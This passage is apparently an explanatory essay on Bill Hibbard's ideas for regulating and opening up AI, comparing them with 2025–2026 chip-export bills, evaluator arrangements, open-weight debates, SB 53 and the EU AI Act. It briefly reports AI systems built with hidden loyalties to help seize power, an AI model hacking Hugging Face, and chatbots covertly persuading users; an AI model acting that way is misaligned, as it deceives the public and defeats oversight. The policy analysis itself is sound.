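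Hibbard described another way around the rule in a list of "wild cards". Saddam Hussein might use his truckloads of $100 bills to buy a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hire brilliant designers in a remote part of Kazakhstan. Sony rated the console at about 6.2 × 10^9 operations per second, so a million of them would have about six times N. Each console is so far below N/M that it would contain no control, so inspectors would have to notice the purchase itself. Connecting a million consoles to work on one problem would have been very hard, which offers some protection.

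### The nearest counterparts in 2026

Members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop people smuggling advanced AI chips to China. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allows inspections, company attestations or signals from the chip that reveal its location. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says that Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that of course it could do this, but never put that in writing. Legislators who rely on industry for technical advice will often face such conflicting claims.

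Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose the mechanism and gives it up to a year to require one. On-site audits need only be "periodic". Rehman has no legal background, but the objection to periodic audits is sound, because an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move the chips.

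Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that by July, lawmakers were trying to add this bill and two other export controls to the annual defence bill, and China had denounced the plan. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes Scott's approval as the last one needed. One of the bills would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. As of 4 December, Congress had not released the final text, so none of this was law.

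These measures differ from Hibbard's chip control more than they seem to. The tracking would show where a chip is, while Hibbard wanted to know what it was doing, in the United States as much as in China. An American company could obey all three bills and still build a cluster of any size.

Some AI companies already have embedded inspectors, but by invitation. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access much like an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto a report. The following month, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups, under which it may redact confidential information or ask them to delay publication. These evaluators can embarrass a company, but they cannot refuse to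 approve its design, as Hibbard's inspectors could have.

The US government indirectly acquired something like that power in 2026. An executive order in June set up voluntary federal access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *Lawfare*, a journal of law and national security, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. In early November, *The Information* reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the arrangement. Hibbard wanted the public to supervise officials who could stop a dangerous project, which it cannot do without seeing the rules they apply.

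Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came closest to Hibbard's milder form of enforcement in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026. Like Hibbard, Amodei wants rules without a general halt. He proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

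David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning regulation bent to serve the industry it is supposed to restrain. A large company can afford inspectors more easily than a small rival can. But the same laws would let the government block Anthropic's training runs, so whether the charge is fair depends on details such as who appoints the evaluators and how large a developer must be before the rules apply.

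### Could officials enforce it?

Hibbard answered doubts that officials could understand an AI's design by arguing that governments employ very clever people, as they did on the Manhattan Project, and that the designers would have the burden of proving safety. He added that if some clever designers refused to cooperate, others just as clever would cooperate. He also argued that safe AIs could later check one another's designs, so human understanding would not limit how intelligent the machines became.

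Putting the burden of proof on designers gives the work to the people who know most. But if nobody can yet prove what an AI values, no honest designer can satisfy the inspector, and the rule becomes the ban that Hibbard had rejected. If the inspector accepts weaker evidence, somebody has to decide how weak it can be. Hibbard's draft leaves open this question, which is the hardest in any licensing scheme.

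Critics also feared that regulation would slow down the law-abiding and let outlaws win. Hibbard answered that outlaws would be even slower, since they would have to hide their computers, network traffic and experts, while the government and major corporations pooled enormous resources. His argument holds as long as powerful AI needs enormous resources. Hibbard conceded that a project might reach human-level intelligence with 10^11 operations per second, ten thousand times less than N, and his only plan for that case was to adapt.

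Hibbard called countries without regulation "a disturbing problem". Hibbard's response in 2003 was mostly to hope, because dictatorships were gradually disappearing and the richer democracies might build a safe AI before anyone else built an unsafe one. *Preserving Human Freedom in the Information Age* (Hibbard, 2020) uses China as the example of a central authority that can watch and control its people with AI. A treaty with inspections would now need the agreement of China, the kind of government Hibbard had hoped would disappear.

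The AI researcher Ben Goertzel told the mailing list that the real division between Hibbard and SIAI was over takeoff speed, because peer review and government regulation have time to work only if AI arrives gradually. Hibbard agreed that regulation would come too late for a very fast takeoff, but he expected years or even decades between the first intelligent machines and the singularity. He reasoned that complex technologies run into unforeseen problems, and that a superintelligence would need long experience of the human world to make good judgements, as children do. He thought it could hardly gather that experience in secret.

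Language models have weakened Hibbard's argument from experience. Developers train them in months, largely on text that people had already written, so a great deal of useful ability has not required the slow learning he expected. He was right that the public would see the machines coming. But if nobody knows how much time there will be after a breakthrough, it is sensible to write the rules before one happens, and in 2003 Hibbard wanted to wait. His 2005 essay is better on this point because it treats building a public movement as urgent.

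In a 2015 interview with Muehlhauser, Hibbard, who supported regulating AI, raised an objection to it. The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 regulated American banks in 37 pages, while the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 took 848. Hibbard blamed much of the growth on regulated firms, whose lawyers add complexity to lighten the burden. With AI, the stakes would be greater, and because "complex details will be AI's forte," as Hibbard put it, the lawyers would have help from the systems being regulated.

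The page counts exaggerate the problem a little because Dodd-Frank covers far more ground, but the worry is still reasonable, and it also applies after a law passes. For example, the Supreme Court was then deciding what "established by the state" meant in a health-care law of 363,086 words. Hibbard's draft rule is a few lines long, but lawyers could argue for years about the meaning of "learning" alone. Hibbard's remedy was for the public to understand the issue and defend its own interests, as Hibbard thought it had done with car safety.

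### Power in the hands of the regulator

The strict version of the plan would create one organisation with the sole right to build the most powerful machines. This proposal is awkward because Hibbard feared rulers who no longer needed soldiers.

In their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar identify three ways in which advanced AI could help a small group, or even one person, seize power. Leaders could use AI systems loyal to them to replace staff who might refuse an order. Somebody could build hidden loyalties into systems that later spread through the government and the army. Or a few people could have exclusive access to unmatched abilities in areas such as strategy and hacking. The safeguards they recommend include sharing access among several independent parties and auditing systems for hidden loyalties.

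A Manhattan Project for AI would grant exclusive access to the technology by law. Competing designs inside the project would guard against technical mistakes but not against a president who controls all the teams. The chip certificates increase this danger, because whoever issues them can shut down any large computer in the country, including a rival's or a newspaper's. Hibbard disliked a similar mechanism when the computer industry wanted it for copyright protection. The milder form, with several licensed projects and outside inspectors, is safer because it concentrates less power, which is Hibbard's main concern.

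Hibbard argued that the government itself must be "under the control of an aggressive public movement", which is the central thesis of the 2005 essay. In Hibbard's view, democracies tend to follow the public on issues it cares about, and lobbyists get their way on the rest. The movement would borrow from campaigns for consumer safety, the environment and arms control. It would take a position between people who want to ban AI and libertarians who want no rules, and would press for public research money and treaties as well as regulation. Hibbard complained that the 2006 Singularity Summit should have included somebody who wanted to regulate AI without banning it.

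Car safety is an encouraging precedent, but deaths in crashes can be counted, while someone whom an AI has skilfully persuaded may never know it and so will not join a campaign about it. Hibbard also listed nine threats and opportunities that would compete for attention, from mass unemployment to perfect virtual entertainment, and several of them would make people want more AI. In the petition experiment by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, conversations with an AI greatly increased signatures, so the owners of the best systems could mobilise people against regulation more easily than Hibbard's movement could mobilise them for it. A movement may well be necessary, but it would be a weak check on a government monopoly if it were the only one.

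### How the public would choose the values

If the movement wins, somebody still has to decide what the machines should value. In the 2005 essay, Hibbard proposed long-term happiness for everyone, with special attention to the least happy, but conceded that questions such as the distribution of wealth and euthanasia are matters of political debate, and that machine values "must ultimately be settled by a political process". Hibbard never designed that process or said who would draft the options, how often people would vote, or what would protect a minority that lost. In the 2015 interview, Hibbard suggested that AI systems that count each person's values might eventually replace direct democracy, which raises the same questions about whoever decides how to weight those values.

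The later proposals deal more with how people form their opinions. Hibbard (2017), in *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, an unpublished letter to the New York Times, argued that people should control how AI uses information about them, which they can do only if they know what the systems are for and how they work. The 2020 proposal turned this into five policies for all equipment that communicates or processes information:

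- Free speech, including encrypted speech, though some speech may bring legal liability.
- Privacy, so that people can limit their words to themselves, a chosen group or everybody.
- Accountability, which rules out anonymous speech. If a corporation is the source, its officers and major owners must be named to everyone the information affects.
- Transparency of source code and designs, with an exception for some military systems.
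- Liability for harms such as libel or incitement to violence, which a human court must decide.

Two of these are hard to reconcile with Hibbard's 2003 plan. That plan relied on whistle-blowers to expose secret projects, and a ban on anonymous speech would deter many of them. Hibbard also wanted inspectors inside the design teams, whereas the 2020 proposal rejects third-party audits on the grounds that hidden information about AI would be too valuable to trust any auditor with. Government inspectors would be just as tempted to misuse that information.

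AI companies have meanwhile asked the public directly how models should behave. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues, describes an experiment in which about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot. The researchers trained one model on these principles and another on principles that Anthropic had written. The two sets overlapped by about half, but the public put more stress on objectivity and accessibility. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias and did about as well at language and mathematics. In 2025 OpenAI asked over 1,000 people from around the world to judge model responses, compared their judgements with its own written rules, and changed some of the rules.

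So ordinary people can write principles that work in a real system, which Hibbard's opponents in 2003 might have doubted. But a thousand volunteers are a small electorate, and each company decided what to do with their answers. Hibbard wanted the public's choice to bind the owner, which would require a law.

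## Why does Hibbard want AI to be transparent, and what are the objections?

A law can bind the owner of an AI only if someone can see what the AI is doing. Hibbard argued for openness in *Open Source AI*, a paper for a workshop in March 2008, and repeated much of the argument in his 2014 book.

Societies depend on specialists, who often make decisions for other people, as legislators do for voters and executives do for shareholders. Someone who acts for others is called their agent, and an agent may prefer to serve their own interests. The usual protection is to let people see what their agents decide and what the agents stand to gain from it.

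Hibbard thinks AI will change everyone's life more than any earlier technology. The people who design it and control the money for it therefore represent all of humanity, "whether they like it or not". Neither the law nor public opinion treats them as representatives, so they may feel no duty to anyone but their employers. Even those who accept a duty to humanity will face intense temptation, because the stakes are so high. Hibbard concludes that the law should recognise them as humanity's agents and that the public should be able to study their designs.

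The word "represent" is too strong. A chemical factory affects everyone downwind, but its manager does not represent them. Hibbard could rely instead on the weaker claim that people exposed to a great risk have a right to know about it. The public also cannot dismiss the head of an AI company the way voters and shareholders can dismiss their agents. Openness therefore protects people only if they can act on what they learn, which is why Hibbard also wants regulation and a public movement.

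In the 2014 book, Hibbard extends the argument to the people who test AI. They would run a powerful system in a simulated world, knowing that it could serve their private purposes if they released it. He therefore wants developers to publish test results.

### Many readers

Hibbard also argued in 2008 that open designs get more scrutiny. Yudkowsky hoped to prove mathematically that an AI would stay friendly. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, had argued that nobody can prove what an AI will be able to achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky replied that he only wanted to prove something about its intentions. Hibbard sided with Legg because an AI has to carry out its intentions in the world.

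That doesn't refute Yudkowsky. A programmer can prove that a chess program always plays the move it rates highest without proving that it will ever win. Hibbard also argued, more modestly and more convincingly, that published proofs often contain mistakes that other people find, and that somebody must still check that the finished AI meets the conditions in the proof.

Making code public does not guarantee that many people will read it. Heartbleed, a flaw in the open-source security library OpenSSL, was publicly visible for about two years before anyone reported it in 2014. Language models are even harder to inspect because their behaviour comes mostly from billions of numbers that even experts can barely interpret, so outsiders learn more by testing such a model than by reading it.

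Hibbard's own evidence for transparency comes from Vis5D, weather graphics software released as open source in 1989. Its users were generous and helpful, and none of Hibbard's fears about giving it away came true. A proprietary system in the same university department led to mistrust and technical problems. Hibbard calls this evidence anecdotal. It is also limited because weather graphics software can't be used to take over a country.

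### Purpose, means and Volkswagen

Hibbard wants the public to know what an AI system is for and how it works. Someone who learns that an AI companion earns money by promoting a candidate can discount its opinions or complain to a legislator. Computer scientists who know how the system works can look for faults and check what the owner says about its purpose.

Volkswagen is Hibbard's example of why that check matters. The company sold diesel cars with software that was supposed to limit pollution. The software recognised official tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them, so the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that trade secrecy let Volkswagen misrepresent what the software did.

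But outsiders caught Volkswagen without reading its code. Researchers at West Virginia University fitted cars with measuring equipment, drove them on ordinary roads and found emissions far above the legal limits. Independent testing can therefore reveal some of what publishing the code would. Testing a conversational AI would be harder because it can behave differently with each customer.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, opposed compulsory publication in its 2016 response to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. It argued that consumers and policymakers could not understand the code, that learning systems keep changing, and that companies would invest less if they lost their secrets. The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, by contrast, recommended open source by default.

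The think tank's objections apply much more to code than to the instructions an owner gives a system, which are often in plain English. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the share of readers choosing a sponsored book more than doubled when the system had one instruction to persuade them, and anyone could have understood that instruction. Publishing instructions would still not reveal whatever a company had trained into the model.

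In *AI On the Internet Should Be Transparent* (2023), Hibbard rejects the alternative of letting a trusted inspector read the secret material, as in the 2020 proposal, and adds that regulators are open to capture. An auditor would also have to analyse the same enormous amount of information, so Hibbard would rather have the work done in public.

Hibbard had earlier been more flexible. In a March 2016 message to the petition's discussion group, he guessed that transparency would depend on scale, with AI systems monitored or inspected according to their computing power. In *We Need AI Transparency*, Hibbard (2019) accepted that national security might need an exception, but not for any AI that interacts with the public.

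Unlike public readers, inspectors can be given legal power to stop a project, and they can examine a dangerous system without giving everyone a copy. But official testers passed Volkswagen's cars for years despite the company's emissions cheating. It is probably best for inspectors to examine code and weights, and for companies to publish purposes, instructions and test results so that outsiders can check the inspectors' work.

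### The campaign

In *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (11 March 2016), Goertzel, Hibbard and colleagues called for AI to be "something the whole human race is doing for itself". They argued that openness about military uses would build pressure for treaties, and that people in poor countries could adapt open technology without waiting for a company to find a profit there. The accompanying petition, *Transparent AI*, ran on the website of iCog Labs, an AI firm in Addis Ababa.

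The article praised OpenAI, then three months old, as a step in the right direction. In a guide to the campaign, Goertzel noted that OpenAI had made no long-term commitment to openness. OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever had already written in a January 2016 email that "it will make sense to start being less open" as AI got closer. The public saw the email only in 2024, which makes it a strong example of why Hibbard wants people to know an organisation's plans.

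Hibbard also sent the White House a response on transparency. After the government published its report, Hibbard (2016) complained in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* that its recommendations were weak. They covered standards for open data and how certain federally funded state and local systems make decisions. Hibbard wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and means of every advanced system.

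The Asilomar AI Principles, 23 guidelines from a conference in California, appeared early in 2017. Hibbard refused to sign them because they required transparency only about why an AI had caused harm and how it had reached a judicial decision. They also called for AI to conform to human values but did not specify how to settle conflicts between people. The public would have to trust "technology elites" to decide what the principles left open.

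The 2023 article proposed requiring any AI that communicates with the public over the internet to publish its source code, design documents and training procedures, along with the goals and instructions its owners and operators give it. As a penalty, a country would deny internet access in its territory to any system that did not comply. Hibbard points to China as proof that a state can block systems carrying content it dislikes. That model is uncomfortable because a government able to block secret AI could also block a newspaper. The government would also have trouble finding a bot that posts through an ordinary person's account.

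In June 2025, Hibbard noted in the list of writings that Dario Amodei was advocating AI transparency. Amodei argued in the New York Times that developers of the most powerful models should publish how they test for and reduce serious risks. His proposal would leave code and owners' instructions secret, so it is a much smaller demand than Hibbard's.

### Helping the careless

The best-known objection to open AI is *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), which Scott Alexander wrote on his blog, Slate Star Codex, days after OpenAI's launch. Alexander imagines a Dr. Good, who will test an AI for as long as safety requires, and a Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. If Dr. Good publishes the design, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on while Dr. Good is still testing, so the most careless person in the world determines how soon the AI is switched on.

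Alexander accepts that openness would prevent anyone from abusing sole possession of AI, but thinks this matters only if progress is slow and AI is easy to control. He also finds a corporate monopoly much less frightening than human extinction. Governments can break up monopolies and regulate those who exploit people.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), explains how openness could make the race to develop AI closer. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to add after the rest of an AI works. A developer with a year's lead can add it and stay ahead, but one whose rivals have the same code may lose the lead by waiting. More rivals make it more likely that one will go ahead without the mechanism. If each developer independently has a 90% chance of waiting, the chance that all wait is 0.9³, or 73%, for three developers and 0.9²⁰,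 or 12%, for twenty.

Bostrom grants that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of AI. But if everyone has the algorithms, the advantage goes to whoever has the most computing power and data. The winners will mostly be people and governments that are already rich and powerful, which should trouble Hibbard in particular.

The result could be different if computing power is plentiful and only one last idea is missing. Bostrom suggests that in a closed race, where each group must make every discovery itself, a group's chance of winning rises faster than its size. In an open race, it rises roughly in proportion to size. With one group of 100 researchers and ten groups of 10, the small groups together would have a 9% chance of producing the winner in a closed race if chances rise with the square of size. In an open race they would have a 50% chance, and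 one of them might then gain control of the future.

Bostrom welcomes openness about goals and safety techniques, so he disagrees with Hibbard mostly about code. Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, took a similar position in her reply to Hibbard's post *Getting the word out about the petition* (2016). She supported transparency but thought that open-sourcing advanced AI would be dangerous. In *Clopen AI* (2016), Krakovna then suggested publishing the code that defines an AI's objective but not the code that pursues it, so that people could judge the goal without being able to run the system. The Volkswagen problem remains, because somebody would still have to check that the published objective was the real one.

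### Hibbard's replies

Hibbard called the objection "valid" in November 2016 but thought governments could deal with it. Anyone building a powerful AI in secret would need many processors, a lot of electricity and network capacity, and contact with the world to gather data. Governments could watch for these signs, as they already watch for signs of weapons programmes, and use AI to help. Hibbard also cited Andrew Ng, then at Baidu, who said better algorithms give a competitor a lead of only a year or so, which would mean that publishing them gives up only a small advantage.

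Hibbard also asked how anyone could know that Dr. Good was good, since the public cannot take this for granted as Alexander does in his story. Hibbard expected a few large systems to dominate, because the leaders could spend their profits on staying ahead. He therefore did not share the hope of OpenAI's founders that openness would produce many AIs of similar strength. He wanted openness so that the public could supervise the large systems.

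Alexander had concluded that AI should not be open source any more than nuclear weapons should. Hibbard answered with an argument from the 2008 paper that nuclear weapons are useful only for killing and harming people, so the elites who control them have reasons not to use them. But an elite that used AI selfishly would become more powerful, and could use it to stop others from developing AI. This is a good reason to fear secrecy, but it doesn't make publication safe, because a published AI might help someone build a weapon that is useful only for killing.

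In *Transparent AGI* (2016), a post on his blog The Multiverse According to Ben, Goertzel argued that openness would also improve the AI. He thought a large, varied community without commercial goals would probably notice risks that a company missed. He added that a complex design would leak from a company anyway as staff left. Goertzel admitted that this argument was not conclusive.

### Open weights in 2026

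Developers now publish the weights (the numbers that training produces) of many strong models. Anyone can download and run such a model, though its developer may keep the training data and methods secret. This is called *open weights*, whereas open source would include the full design and code.

Hibbard's detection plan works badly against downloaded models because it relies mainly on signs of training, which the original developer has already done. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. It would fit in the memory of 13 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips, few enough for a small company to keep in a cupboard. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* adds that users can modify such models however they like and that the models' spread is irreversible, though open weights also allow more independent research and testing.

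Alexander has nevertheless softened his view, and is neutral in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026). He once pictured AI as an algorithm whose release would let anyone become a leading laboratory, but people who download weights can use a model without being able to build its successor. The best open models have also stayed about six months behind the best closed ones, which gives everyone else some time to prepare.

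Alexander expects governments to ban open models after criminals use them to do billions of dollars of damage. He expects a similar reaction to the first small bioterrorist attack that uses AI, well before a catastrophic one. Relying on this is a gamble, as he partly admits, because the first attack might not be small. A ban would stop new releases, but it would not delete the copies people already had.

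The known incidents do not clearly favour secrecy. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) names an OpenAI model's hack of Hugging Face as one of two events that made the debate urgent, and OpenAI does not release the weights of its strongest models. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in attacks on about thirty organisations. Anthropic could detect this and close the accounts, but no company can do that with a downloaded model, so the misuse of open models is much harder to count.

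Open weights spread some power. A charity can run its own model without a company's permission, and a small open model that nearly anyone could run did well in the British persuasion experiments. But *Open Weight Durability* (2026) argues that these releases lose money and depend on temporary conditions, including overinvestment and the lead held by OpenAI and Anthropic. A laboratory that took the lead would probably stop publishing its weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release advanced models, so developers largely decide for themselves.

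Published weights also provide much less transparency than Hibbard wants. They do not show what a company using the model has told it to do, or who is paying. Omniscience could run on an open-weight model, and its purpose could still be secret.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. For each new model, they must also publish its intended uses and a summary of their risk assessments. They may redact trade secrets.

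The law defines a catastrophe as an event, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The definition doesn't cover political manipulation. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, whereas Hibbard would have cut the system off from the internet.

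Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Steering readers towards a sponsored e-book is unlikely to qualify, and it is unclear whether changing somebody's vote would. The Act also requires chatbots to make clear that they are machines unless this is obvious, a duty scheduled to take effect on 2 August 2026.

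| What Hibbard wants published | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the system is for | Intended uses of large new models | For most chatbots, only that they are AI |
| Owners' goals and instructions | No | No |
| Training procedures | No | A summary of the training content |
| Source code and designs | No | No, but regulators can demand documents |
| Test results | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Mostly for regulators only |

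Neither law requires a company to publish the instructions it gives a chatbot, which are the part of the chatbot's workings that the public could most easily understand and the best evidence of its purpose. The omission also weakens the European ban on manipulation, because regulators can't punish manipulation that nobody notices. Readers in the bookshop experiment seldom noticed when the chatbot hid its attempts to persuade them.
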